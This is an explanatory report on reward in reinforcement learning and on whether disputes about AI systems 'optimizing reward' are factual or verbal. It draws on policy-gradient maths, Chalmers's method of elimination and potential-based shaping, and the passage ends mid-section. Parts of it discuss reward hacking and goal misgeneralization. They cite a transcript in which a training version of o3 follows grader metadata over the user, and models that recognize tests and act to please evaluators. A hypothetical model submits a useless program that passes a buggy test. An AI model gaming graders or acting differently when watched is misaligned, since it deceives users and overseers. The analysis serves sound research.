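# Which disagreements about reward and AI goals are about facts and which are about words

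## What does reward do when a model is trained?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. Engineers have used this method to build programs that play chess and Go and to run the cooling of data centres, and AI companies now use it on nearly every large language model. AI researchers have argued for years over whether systems trained this way "optimize reward", whether "reward hacking" (a label for several kinds of cheating on a scored task) proves that they do, and whether such systems have goals at all. In some of these arguments the two sides expect different behaviour from the same system, while in others they expect the same behaviour but use a word differently. Telling the two kinds apart requires knowing what reward does during training.

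Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The state is the situation the system faces, here the current temperature. An action is something the system can do, here switching the heater on or off. The policy maps each state to an action, or more exactly to a probability for each action. One possible policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The reward function assigns a number to what happens, here 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At the start the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly, but over many rounds of trial and error the policy becomes sensible.

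A reward is given at a single step, and the return is the total reward over a whole run. Later rewards often count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Without discounting, a thermostat that keeps the room in range for 50 steps out of 60 has a return of 50.

In modern systems the policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. An algorithm changes θ repeatedly during training, but θ normally stays fixed during deployment, when people use the system. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes for language models, reinforcement learning runs until performance stops improving, and the company then serves the resulting model to its users. Reward therefore affects such a model only before it is deployed.

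### One update, worked by hand

The training algorithm's objective is J(θ), the expected return of a policy with parameters θ. This is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. Training searches for values of θ that make J(θ) large, usually by taking many small steps in directions that increase it.

The simplest algorithm of this kind is REINFORCE, which O'Reilly's *REINFORCE* traces to a 1992 paper by Ronald J. Williams. The policy acts, the algorithm records the action a, the state s and the return R, and then it changes the parameters:

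θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The update makes the action the policy just took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed.

One line of calculus shows why this increases J. Suppose each run consists of a single action. Then J is the sum, over the possible actions, of each action's probability times its reward, and its gradient is the sum of r(a) · ∇π(a). Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, the gradient is also the sum of π(a) · r(a) · ∇ log π(a), which is the average of r(a) · ∇ log π(a) over the actions the policy takes. One sampled action therefore gives a noisy estimate of the gradient that is right on average, and the algorithm doesn't need to know how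 the environment works.

A simple example is a policy with one parameter, θ, two actions, and no states to tell apart. It chooses A with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and otherwise B. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the learning rate is 1. At θ = 0, the probability of A is 0.50. If the policy chooses A, ∇ log π is 1 − σ(θ) = 0.5, so θ becomes 0 + 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the probability of A rises to 0.62. If it chooses A again, θ rises to about 0.88 and the probability to about 0.71. The steps shrink as the probability of A approaches 1.

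Suppose instead that the policy had chosen B on its first turn. The direction for B is −0.5, but multiplying it by the reward of 0 leaves θ unchanged. Averaged over the two equally likely choices, the expected step is 0.25. This equals the slope of J, because in this example J(θ) = σ(θ), whose slope at θ = 0 is 0.25.

The reward of 1 was used only as a multiplier in the update formula. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training language models to act as judges, describes reward for large models in almost the same way, as "a scalar weighting factor on the policy gradient". After the update, only θ = 0.5 remains. The policy has no input that carries the reward, and a fresh copy with θ set to 0.5 by hand, without any training, would behave identically.

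In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer (2022) contrasts this with the usual comparison of reinforcement learning to training a dog with biscuits. A dog that sits tastes the biscuit, and can come to sit for the sake of biscuits. In the basic setup, the network has no equivalent of tasting the biscuit. Some time after it acts, the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust its parameters slightly.

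REINFORCE doesn't require a network to receive reward as an input or to predict it, but engineers can build systems that do either. Decision Transformers, a family of models that generate actions the way a language model generates text, take reward figures as an input. Many other systems train a second component, the critic, to predict the return. The critic often shares part of its network with the policy, so learning to predict reward also changes the parts of the network used to choose actions.

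In current practice, an answer can earn reward without being reinforced, though the toy example suggests otherwise. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *CDE* (2025) classes as a REINFORCE-style algorithm, has the model produce a group of answers to the same question and scores each answer relative to the group's average. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out that if all the answers earn the same reward, the update is zero, whether they were all right or all wrong. With the toy policy, two A's in a group would each earn 1 and leave θ unchanged. A group of one A and one B would increase θ, and the B, which earned 0, would contribute as much to the increase as the A.

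### What changes with language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt, the action is the response, and the policy is the model itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) distinguishes two main sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. The reward model's output is then used as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed checker such as a unit test or a theorem prover scores the response. In this report, "grader" means whatever produces the score, whether that is a test suite, a reward model, another AI or a person.

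A response usually gets a single score, and GRPO gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in that response the same credit. It therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem. This also applies to the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If that reasoning includes a guess about what the test will check, and the answer passes when others in its group fail, the update makes that guess more likely too.

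The largest difference from the toy is where training starts. The toy policy began as a single zero and the thermostat as a random rule. A language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which it learned to predict a huge amount of text, including textbooks on reinforcement learning, code for test suites, and long arguments about whether AI systems will pursue reward. So before reward has changed its parameters, a large model can already define reward, explain what a grader is, and guess fairly well what a particular grader would accept.

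This last claim is partly an inference from what pretraining data contain. The nearest experimental support comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The researchers trained models on invented documents about what graders reward, written in the style of pretraining text, and the models' behaviour on later tasks shifted accordingly. No reward was attached to the documents, so the information about reward entered the network as text, not through the update rule. However, the models had already been through some reinforcement learning, and the result therefore does not settle how much a purely pretrained model knows.

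Information of this sort can also appear in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues print a transcript, which they describe as cherry-picked, in which a user asks a late training version of OpenAI's o3 model for an odd number, while metadata in the same input shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model followed the grader instead of the user. Its input included a description of the reward, but not the number that would multiply the gradient.

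None of this shows that a language model pursues reward. A policy can score highly without representing reward in any way, as Højmark and colleagues also note. But it does mean that an argument from the toy case, where the policy has no concept of reward to act on, needs further support before it applies to a language model. Turner wrote in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the best-known statement of one side, that he had not yet tried to analyse the pretrained case.

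### Three places for a target

People speak freely of an AI system's target, aim or objective. There are at least three places where such a thing might be.

An AI system's "goal" can mean three things. It can mean the developers' intention, which is the outcome they want from the system. It can mean the training objective, which is the quantity that the algorithm increases. It can also mean whatever the trained policy steers toward when it acts, if it steers toward anything.

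The intention and the training objective can differ because people write reward functions badly. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a reasonable-looking reward function for a self-driving car, which adds 1 for each stretch of progress and subtracts 1 for a crash. A car that completes four stretches and then crashes has a return of 3, while a parked car has a return of 0, so an algorithm that raises expected return will favour the drive that ends in a crash. Knox and his colleagues checked nine published reward functions for autonomous driving and found that seven ranked a drive ending in a crash above not driving at all.

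The training objective is not always reward alone. Developers who start from a capable pretrained model commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original, so that training does not ruin it. In Lambert's notation, the algorithm raises the expected reward minus β times a measure of the distance between the new policy and the old one, where the developers set β. Strictly speaking, such an algorithm does not maximize reward either, because it accepts less reward in exchange for staying close to the original model.

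A policy can learn to pursue something other than the training objective even when the reward function is faultless. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It received positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and negative reward for visiting a wrong one, so the reward function matched what the developers wanted. During training, the agent had a partner that always visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, while still steering around obstacles with great skill.

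The rewards could not have prevented this, because as long as the partner is reliable, "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in order" lead to the same actions and earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes such failures as typically arising when several possible objectives fit the training situations equally well and lead to different actions only in new ones. So even someone who knows the exact reward function, and knows that training raised J(θ), cannot tell from that alone what the policy will do once the situation changes.

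Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini drew similar distinctions in September 2018, in the post that opened DeepMind's safety research blog (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). According to Analytics India Magazine, they distinguished between an ideal specification (the "wishes"), a design specification (the "blueprint") and a revealed specification (the "behaviour"). The revealed specification concerns what the system does and leaves open whether anything inside the network represents a goal.

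Ordinary technical writing blurs the difference between a trained model and the process that trains it, mostly through the word "agent". *KnowRL* (2025), a paper on teaching language models the limits of their own knowledge, gives a standard definition of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and updates its policy to maximize its expected return. Since this agent updates its own policy, it must be the policy together with the training algorithm. It is fair to say that this combination works to raise reward, because that is what the algorithm is for. But after deployment, people talk to the policy by itself. So when a researcher says that "the AI optimizes reward", the claim could be about what the developers wanted, what the training algorithm raised, or what the trained model steers toward.

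## What makes a dispute verbal, and how can one find out?

Two people who take "the AI optimizes reward" in different senses can argue about it without disagreeing about any AI system. The philosopher William James gives a well-known example of such an argument in *What Pragmatism Means* (1907). He came back from a walk to find his camping party evenly split over a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man runs round the tree to see it, but it moves as fast as he does and always keeps the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the party disagreed about whether he also goes round the squirrel.

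James replied that it depends on what one means by going round. If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, south, west and north again, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, he does not, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. Most of the campers accepted this answer. One or two called it "a shuffling evasion" and said they had meant plain English "round".

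The campers in James's story agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, and disagreed only about how to describe it. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starts from that story, defines such disputes and develops a method for detecting them. A verbal dispute is, roughly, one that arises only because the parties disagree about what a word means. A substantive dispute remains even when they agree on the meanings of their words.

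### Why a difference in meaning is not enough for a definition

One obvious way to define a verbal dispute is that the two parties use the same sentence to express different propositions, where a proposition is what a sentence states and is either true or false. One camper says the man goes around the squirrel, meaning that he passes to its north, east, south and west, while the other denies it, meaning that he doesn't pass its front, right, back and left. Their dispute is verbal because each would accept what the other means.

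Chalmers thinks this definition is too narrow. Suppose both campers defer to their community about what "go round" means, as most people do with medical terms, and English speakers use it in only one sense, say the compass sense. Then one camper asserts the same proposition that the other denies, and one of them is wrong, but only about English. They still agree about everything the man and the squirrel did, so the argument is as pointless as before.

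Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, quotes a similar case from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a native speaker of German, answers in English that there are far fewer. The German word "Billion" means 10¹², and Guido assumes that the English word does too. Since he intends to speak ordinary American English, he is literally denying that the earth has more than 7 × 10⁹ people. Yet he and Fozzy agree about the size of the world's population, and looking up "billion" in a dictionary would end their dispute.

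A dispute can be verbal even if neither party has a definition in mind or could give one. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish. The naturalist Linnaeus denies it, but Ishmael accepts from him that the whale has lungs and warm blood, so they disagree only about what to call a "fish".

Chalmers therefore defines a dispute over a sentence as broadly verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. He says "broadly" because the definition covers Guido and the deferring campers as well as people who express different propositions.

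Much depends on how one reads the definition. The meaning of a word cannot be just the set of things it applies to, because two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer also disagree about which people are murderers, but they can mean the same thing by "murderer". "In virtue of" has to mean that the disagreement over meaning explains the dispute, not merely that it caused it. If two colleagues fall out over the meaning of a word and then contradict each other out of spite about everything else, the first disagreement causes the later ones, but the later ones are not verbal. "Wholly" allows for partly verbal disputes, in which the parties mean different things by a sentence and also disagree about some of the facts. Agreement can be verbal too, when people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently.

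Chalmers also gives a rough check, which is to ask whether reasonable parties would agree on the sentence if they agreed on the meaning of the word. In a set of lecture slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, he says that people who agree on what "planet" means will agree on whether Pluto is one, while people who agree on what "killed" means may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

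Cohnitz has two objections to the definition. It requires speakers to have at least tacit beliefs about what their words mean, but young children use words competently before they can think about meanings. And in one sense Guido has no false belief about meaning, since he would agree that "billion" means a billion. Cohnitz prefers to explain the difference by how people are disposed to apply a word across possible situations. This may well be the better theory, but it classifies the billion case the same way. Chalmers offers his wording as a pointer to a familiar phenomenon and does not insist on it as an exact definition.

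Whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal depends on who is having it. James's campers have a verbal dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel". Two people who agree that the man went round some animal, but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, would have a substantive dispute over the same sentence. Chalmers thinks the free will debate contains both kinds of dispute. P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson may really disagree about moral responsibility, while J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about responsibility and differ only over whether to call what people have "free will". Asking whether the free will debate is verbal is therefore incomplete without saying whose dispute is meant, and showing that one pair's dispute is verbal doesn't show that another pair's is.

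### The method of elimination

It's hard to find out directly whether two people mean the same thing, because people are bad at saying what they mean. Chalmers's method avoids the problem by taking the word away:

1. Bar the contested word. The parties may not use it or talk about it, and it saves time to bar its undisputed synonyms as well.
2. Look for a sentence, in the words that remain, about which the parties still disagree non-verbally, and which is part of the original dispute.
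3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by. If there is none, the original dispute was verbal, apart from one exception.

The requirement that the new sentence be part of the old dispute keeps out irrelevant differences. The campers may also disagree about tomorrow's weather, but settling that would not help resolve their dispute about the squirrel. As a working test, Chalmers asks whether the parties would come to agree on the old sentence if they agreed that the new one is true, and also if they agreed that it is false.

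He excludes cases where the new sentence settles the old one only by settling what the word means. Suppose two people accept that the president of the astronomical society decides what "planet" means, and they know what each candidate would decide. Settling who is president would then settle their dispute about Pluto, but only by fixing the use of "planet", so this doesn't make the dispute about Pluto substantive.

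The dispute over free will shows how much the method's results can vary. A compatibilist holds that people can have free will even if earlier events fix everything they do (determinism). An incompatibilist holds that they can't. Under the method, neither may use the term "free will".

They may find nothing left to argue about. Perhaps both think determinism leaves room for a modest degree of moral responsibility, but not for the stronger kind that would justify punishing people because they deserve to suffer. In that case they differed only over whether "free will" requires the stronger kind.

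They may instead find a clearer dispute, such as whether determinism rules out moral responsibility. Sometimes it will be unclear whether this new dispute is also verbal, because "moral responsibility" has several senses too. They can then bar that phrase as well and start again.

Or they may be left with several disputes at once. For example, they might disagree about responsibility and about whether anyone could ever have acted otherwise. Chalmers requires only that a replacement sentence capture some aspect of the original dispute, so one contested word can cover several questions. "Is there free will?" is then a poor question because it combines several substantive ones. Each needs its own argument, and someone may side with the compatibilist on one and the incompatibilist on another.

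For questions of the form "What is X?", which are common in philosophy, Chalmers has a quicker variant, the subscript gambit. One person might say that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The gambit is to stop using the word "freedom", call the first ability "freedom₁" and the second "freedom₂", and see whether the two people still disagree. They do if one thinks that moral responsibility requires freedom₂ and the other thinks that freedom₁ is enough. If they instead agree that freedom₁ brings a weaker kind of responsibility and has some value, and that freedom₂ would be worth more if anyone had it, they were only arguing about the word "freedom".

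At this point people often protest that they still disagree about which of the two is *really* freedom. James's campers who wanted plain English "round" made much the same protest. Chalmers asks what could depend on the answer. There may be a fact about which sense fits common usage, and linguists or psychologists could look for it. But someone who already knows everything else about freedom₁ and freedom₂, including how valuable each is, would learn nothing more about people and their choices from the answer.

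He considers a possible counterexample in which someone offers a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel. Something then depends on the answer, but the parties can still find it by settling how to use the words. A dispute about the exact position of a particle is normally just as pointless, but if the course of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on that position, no decision about words would help.

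### Playing Taboo

Many people outside academic philosophy know the same idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The name comes from a party game in which players get their partner to guess a word without using it or a few related words. Yudkowsky describes baseball, for instance, as involving "a long wooden cylinder", a thrown spheroid and four safe positions.

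Yudkowsky's main example is a tree that falls in a deserted forest. Albert says it makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. If they stop using the word "sound", Albert says the tree causes acoustic vibrations and Barry says it causes no auditory experiences, and these claims don't conflict. Yudkowsky compares this with an argument about whether Socrates is human. Albert counts someone as human only if hemlock would kill him, and Barry only if it would not. If both say Socrates is human, they seem to agree, but Albert expects Socrates to die when he drinks the hemlock and Barry expects him to survive. Removing the word can therefore expose a disagreement as well as dissolve one. Yudkowsky suspects that the word "God" hides many such disagreements between religions.

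This differs from Chalmers's method mainly in what the parties may say once the word is barred. Chalmers lets them introduce new labels, such as freedom₁, while Yudkowsky warns against inventing a replacement word and tells people to "describe outward observables and interior mechanisms". The warning is useful because a replacement word may bring back the old confusion. Someone who bars "free will" and then talks about what people can "choose" or "decide" has probably made little progress, and Yudkowsky would bar those words too. Subscripts are harmless as long as each has a stated definition that both parties can check.

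His advice also tends to focus on what people expect to observe. James drew a similar lesson from the squirrel example, that a serious dispute must make some practical difference. Chalmers's method does not require this. Once the disputed word is removed, the parties may still disagree about moral responsibility, which no instrument measures. Testing whether two claims predict different observations is therefore separate from testing whether a dispute continues without the disputed word.

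### When the words run out

The exception in the third step covers cases where a language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If a language's only predicate were "tall", speakers who barred that word could no longer state any disagreement about anyone's height, though the disagreement might be real. Chalmers thinks that English also lacks substitute words in a few cases.

In a moral dispute, a Kantian and a consequentialist may agree about everything an action involves and everything it will cause, but disagree about whether it is right. If they bar the word "right", they can ask what people ought to do, but "ought" here is close to a synonym. Once they bar every moral word, they have no words left to state their disagreement. The same happens when two people disagree about whether mice are conscious. They can ask whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it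 is like to be a mouse, but these are the same question.

Both disputes would be verbal by the simple rule. Chalmers finds this hard to believe and says that the parties have reached bedrock, meaning a substantive dispute about a concept so basic that nobody can explain what is at issue in more basic terms. He adds that this claim is rarely plausible. If two people agree on everything they can say about a vehicle without the word "car" or its synonyms, and still disagree about whether it is a car, they disagree about a word.

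Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way to tell which concepts are bedrock. Daniel Dennett, for example, holds that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty, while Chalmers holds that a substantive question remains. On Dennett's view, some disputes that Chalmers calls bedrock are verbal. The method cannot settle their disagreement, because they disagree about when to stop applying it. Other philosophers may deny that there is any proper stopping point, and hold that related words can only be explained by one another, "conscious" by "see" as well as "see" by "conscious". Chalmers has no conclusive argument against this view, but he thinks that explaining a dispute about seeing in terms of consciousness clarifies it, while explaining a dispute about consciousness in terms of seeing does not.

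The philosopher Eli Hirsch has proposed another criterion, which does not involve barring words. In Chalmers's paraphrase, we imagine one community in which everyone talks as the first party does, and another in which everyone talks as the second does. The dispute is verbal if, on the correct interpretation of both languages, the two parties would agree that each speaks the truth in their own language. This works well for the squirrel dispute, even if the campers defer to their community's usage, because the two imagined communities would give "go round" different meanings.

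Chalmers objects that Hirsch's criterion misses some verbal disputes. Suppose Sue said something false that she believed, and Bob says she lied, because he assumes without much thought that any false statement is a lie. A moment's reflection on the concept of lying would change his mind. Bob isn't deferring to anyone, so surrounding him with people who talk as he does would not change what he means. The criterion therefore seems to make his dispute with someone who says Sue did not lie substantive, even though they agree about what Sue said and believed.

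Chalmers also objects to the principle of charity, which Hirsch uses to interpret the imagined speakers. A charitable interpreter avoids attributing certain kinds of error to people. If members of one well-informed community say that only humans are conscious, and members of another say that flies are too, a charitable interpreter will conclude that they use "conscious" in different senses. But if consciousness is a bedrock concept, the two communities may mean the same thing, and one may be badly wrong. This objection persuades only people who already accept bedrock concepts, so it gives others no reason to reject Hirsch's criterion.

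Cohnitz thinks that philosophers can appeal to bedrock too easily, since their disputes usually involve fundamental terms. In an example he takes from another of Chalmers's papers, two apples lie on a table. Humans say that there are two objects on the table. Martians, whose common sense treats any collection of objects as a further object, say that there are three. One could try to settle the dispute by saying that the table holds two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". Cohnitz replies that this might not work, because if humans and Martians have different basic concepts of existence, they may still disagree about whether m-objects really exist.

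On Chalmers's account, the dispute between the human and the Martian would be substantive, because it survives every change of vocabulary. Cohnitz says that they are still talking past each other. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. They are arguing only because they use some key term differently, but no distinction that both can grasp would end the argument. In a shallow conceptual disagreement, such as the one between Fozzy and Guido, drawing such a distinction ends the argument.

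When two people cannot state their dispute without the contested word and still disagree, they may share a basic concept and disagree about the world, or they may unknowingly have different basic concepts. Cohnitz makes a good case that the second is possible. He also concedes that his definitions do not show whether actual disputes about logic or existence are like this, and that finding out would take independent evidence. Chalmers, too, is more cautious than the complaint suggests. He says that people in this position must still work out by other means whether their dispute is bedrock or verbal.

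### Using the diagnosis to end an argument

The method gives limited support for dismissing a debate as merely verbal. Chalmers counts the parties' success in stating a non-verbal disagreement without the word as strong evidence that the dispute had substance, but he counts failure only as some evidence that it didn't. The parties may not have looked hard enough. A wine taster who can reliably tell two vineyards apart may be unable to say how without using the word "earthy", even though the difference between the wines is real.

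People who mean different things by their words may still disagree. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that speakers can disagree even when what they literally say is compatible. For example, one person says that a helium nucleus has one proton, and another answers that it has two. On a widely held theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are literally true. The speakers still disagree about helium, because each also conveys that there are no more protons than that.

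Here the words mean the same for both speakers, but Plunkett and Sundell think something similar happens when the meanings differ. Oscar and Callie have both tasted the chili they are cooking. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it's not spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and there is no settled standard for how hot a dish must be to count as spicy. Each is right by their own standard, but each is also pressing the other to adopt that standard, and these demands conflict.

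Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. The speakers use a word, without explicitly talking about it, to advance competing views of how people should use it. Speakers can also use a word to share information about how people already use it. If a visitor at a party asks what counts as tall around here, and the host nods at a man in plain view and says "Feynman is tall", the host is reporting a local standard. Oscar and Callie are instead trying to set a standard for "spicy", which matters to them because cooks who have agreed that the chili is spicy tend to stop adding spice.

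The argument about the chili is verbal by Chalmers's definition, but he distinguishes verbal disputes from *merely* verbal ones, in which nothing important depends on the word. He accepts that a lot can depend on a word. A court may have to decide what counts as murder or marriage, and its answer changes people's lives. "Torture" and "terrorism" still carry condemnation after their senses have been carefully distinguished, so it matters which acts a community describes with them. He treats the astronomers' argument about Pluto in the same way. They were deciding what "planet" should mean, given the word's role in science and the wider culture. His view here differs little in substance from that of Plunkett and Sundell, who would stress that Oscar and Callie really do disagree.

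It is less clear how widely the idea of metalinguistic negotiation applies. Sundell and Plunkett, in *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, suggest that it best describes debates in many areas, including some within philosophy. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, replies that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The chili example gives some support to both sides. Oscar and Callie do seem to be negotiating over the word "spicy", but they might be doing so because they want to eat different things, in which case they would disagree even if neither had spoken.

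A negotiation over how to use a word calls for different evidence from a dispute about facts. Oscar and Callie already agree on the taste, so another spoonful will not help them, just as a better telescope would not have helped the astronomers decide what to call Pluto. Oscar and Callie need to consider what will happen if everyone in the kitchen uses "spicy" Oscar's way or Callie's. They could also stop using the word and discuss whether to add another pepper.

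## When do two descriptions of an agent predict different things?

The second test is to compare what each party to a dispute expects to observe. It goes back to the founders of pragmatism. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce proposed clarifying our idea of a thing by listing the practical effects we expect the thing to have, and he held that the idea contains nothing beyond them. To call a stone hard, for instance, is to expect that few other things will scratch it. James took this rule from Peirce and applied it to the squirrel. It also works on Yudkowsky's Albert and Barry, who argued about the tree in the deserted forest. If they had left a recorder beside the tree, both would expect to hear the same crash on it.

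Peirce's rule is a contested theory of meaning. The test relies only on the weaker idea that if two claims predict the same observations, no observation will show which is true.

Probabilities make this exact. Two claims diverge in their predictions if they give different probabilities to some possible observation. The strength of an observation as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if one claim is true divided by its probability if the other is. Bayes's rule then says how far to change one's mind:

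odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

### A thousand episodes that teach nothing

Suppose two researchers disagree about how a coding model chooses between possible answers. One holds the task hypothesis, that the model picks the answer that completes the task. The other holds the grader hypothesis, that it picks the answer it expects the grader to score highest. Both allow for mistakes by the model, so each expects that 95% of the time it will pick the answer that fits their hypothesis.

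If the grader is good, the answer that completes the task also scores highest. Under both hypotheses, the model then picks that answer with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 1 whether the model picks it (0.95/0.95) or not (0.05/0.05), so a researcher who starts with odds of 1:9 for the grader hypothesis will still be at 1:9 after a thousand such episodes. The episodes do count against other hypotheses, such as that the model answers at random.

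Now suppose the test suite has a bug, so that a useless program passes every test and a correct one fails. The model would submit the useless program with probability 0.05 under the task hypothesis and 0.95 under the grader hypothesis. If it does submit the useless program, the likelihood ratio is 19, and the odds of the grader hypothesis go from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of about 68%. A second such submission would raise it to about 98%. If the model had submitted the correct program the first time, the odds would have fallen to 1:171, or about 0.6%.

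The researchers can agree on all of this and still reach different conclusions if they started with different odds. Someone who started at 1:99 would be at only 16% after the first useless program. The figure of 98% assumes that the two choices are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. If the researchers ran the same prompt twice, some quirk of its wording might explain both choices, so the second would be weaker evidence.

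The ratio of 19 also depends on what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses the example of a dog and some unattended food. We know roughly what dogs want, so we can infer what this one believes from what it does. Researchers are unsure about both the drives and the beliefs of a language model. A model that submits the useless program may have been trying to complete the task but misunderstood it. The task hypothesis allows for this in its 0.05. Anyone who thinks misunderstandings are more common should raise that number before the experiment, because a hypothesis predicts nothing if every bad result can be explained away afterwards.

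A model's beliefs can also mislead researchers in the other direction. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models told about a grader's preference recognized the situation as a test. One model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward this. Suppose a grader-following model would recognize the researchers' faulty test suite as a test half the time, and would then submit the correct program to please whoever was really judging it. Under the grader hypothesis, each program now has a probability of 0.5. A useless program still favours the grader hypothesis by a factor of 10, but a correct program counts against it by a factor of only 1.9, down from 19. So if the model may have recognized the test, good behaviour is much weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

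### Two reward functions, one behaviour

The task and grader hypotheses make the same predictions in some situations and different ones in others. Some other descriptions of an agent make the same predictions in far more situations, and engineers deliberately use one such family.

When reward arrives only at the end of a long task, a learner gets little feedback at first, so engineers often add small rewards for progress. This practice, called shaping, can go wrong. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

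Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of shaping that avoids this. The engineer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward function R with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters and γ is the discount factor. The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state of higher potential and pays for moving back down.

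Take a chain of three states: s₀, s₁ and a goal, where the run ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and R is 1 on arrival at the goal and 0 otherwise. The potentials of s₀, s₁ and the goal are 0, 0.5 and 0.

| | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Step from s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| Step from s₁ to the goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Step from s₁ back to s₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
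| Return for going straight to the goal | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 |

Under R′, going from s₀ to s₁ and back earns 0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the trip. A plain bonus of 0.45 for each step from s₀ to s₁, with no penalty for going back, would have repeated the bicycle mistake, because shuttling between s₀ and s₁ forever would be worth 0.45/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, while going straight to the goal would be worth 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35.

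The same cancellation happens for any potential. When we add up the shaping terms over a whole run, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) is left, as long as the potential is 0 where the run ends. If the run never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Shaping therefore changes the return of every run from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy under R is also the best under R′. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward function, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

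Two people who disagree about whether a fully trained agent is maximizing R or R′ can't settle it by watching the agent walk straight down the chain, because both descriptions predict the same best choice in every state. Watching the training might have helped, since the learner gets 0.45 for its first step forward under R′ but gets nothing under R until it reaches the goal. Ng and colleagues found that well-chosen potentials made agents learn faster on small grids. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that later studies also reported faster learning, though mostly on grids and other simple systems. R and R′ are thus equivalent relative to the finished agent's choices, but not relative to a larger class of observations that includes the training.

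Even the training record may not be enough. In Q-learning, a common training algorithm, the learner stores an estimate of the future return for each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with estimates higher by the shaping potential, Φ(s). He proves that, given the same experiences, the two learners change their estimates by the same amounts. Under nearly all the rules that engineers use for choosing actions, they also choose each next action with the same probabilities, so a record of their actions would not show which one received the shaping rewards. Someone who could read the stored estimates and knew their starting values could tell the learners apart.

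### How far behaviour identifies a reward function

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer the goals of a person or machine from its behavior and express them as a reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what unlimited data of various kinds could reveal about a reward function.

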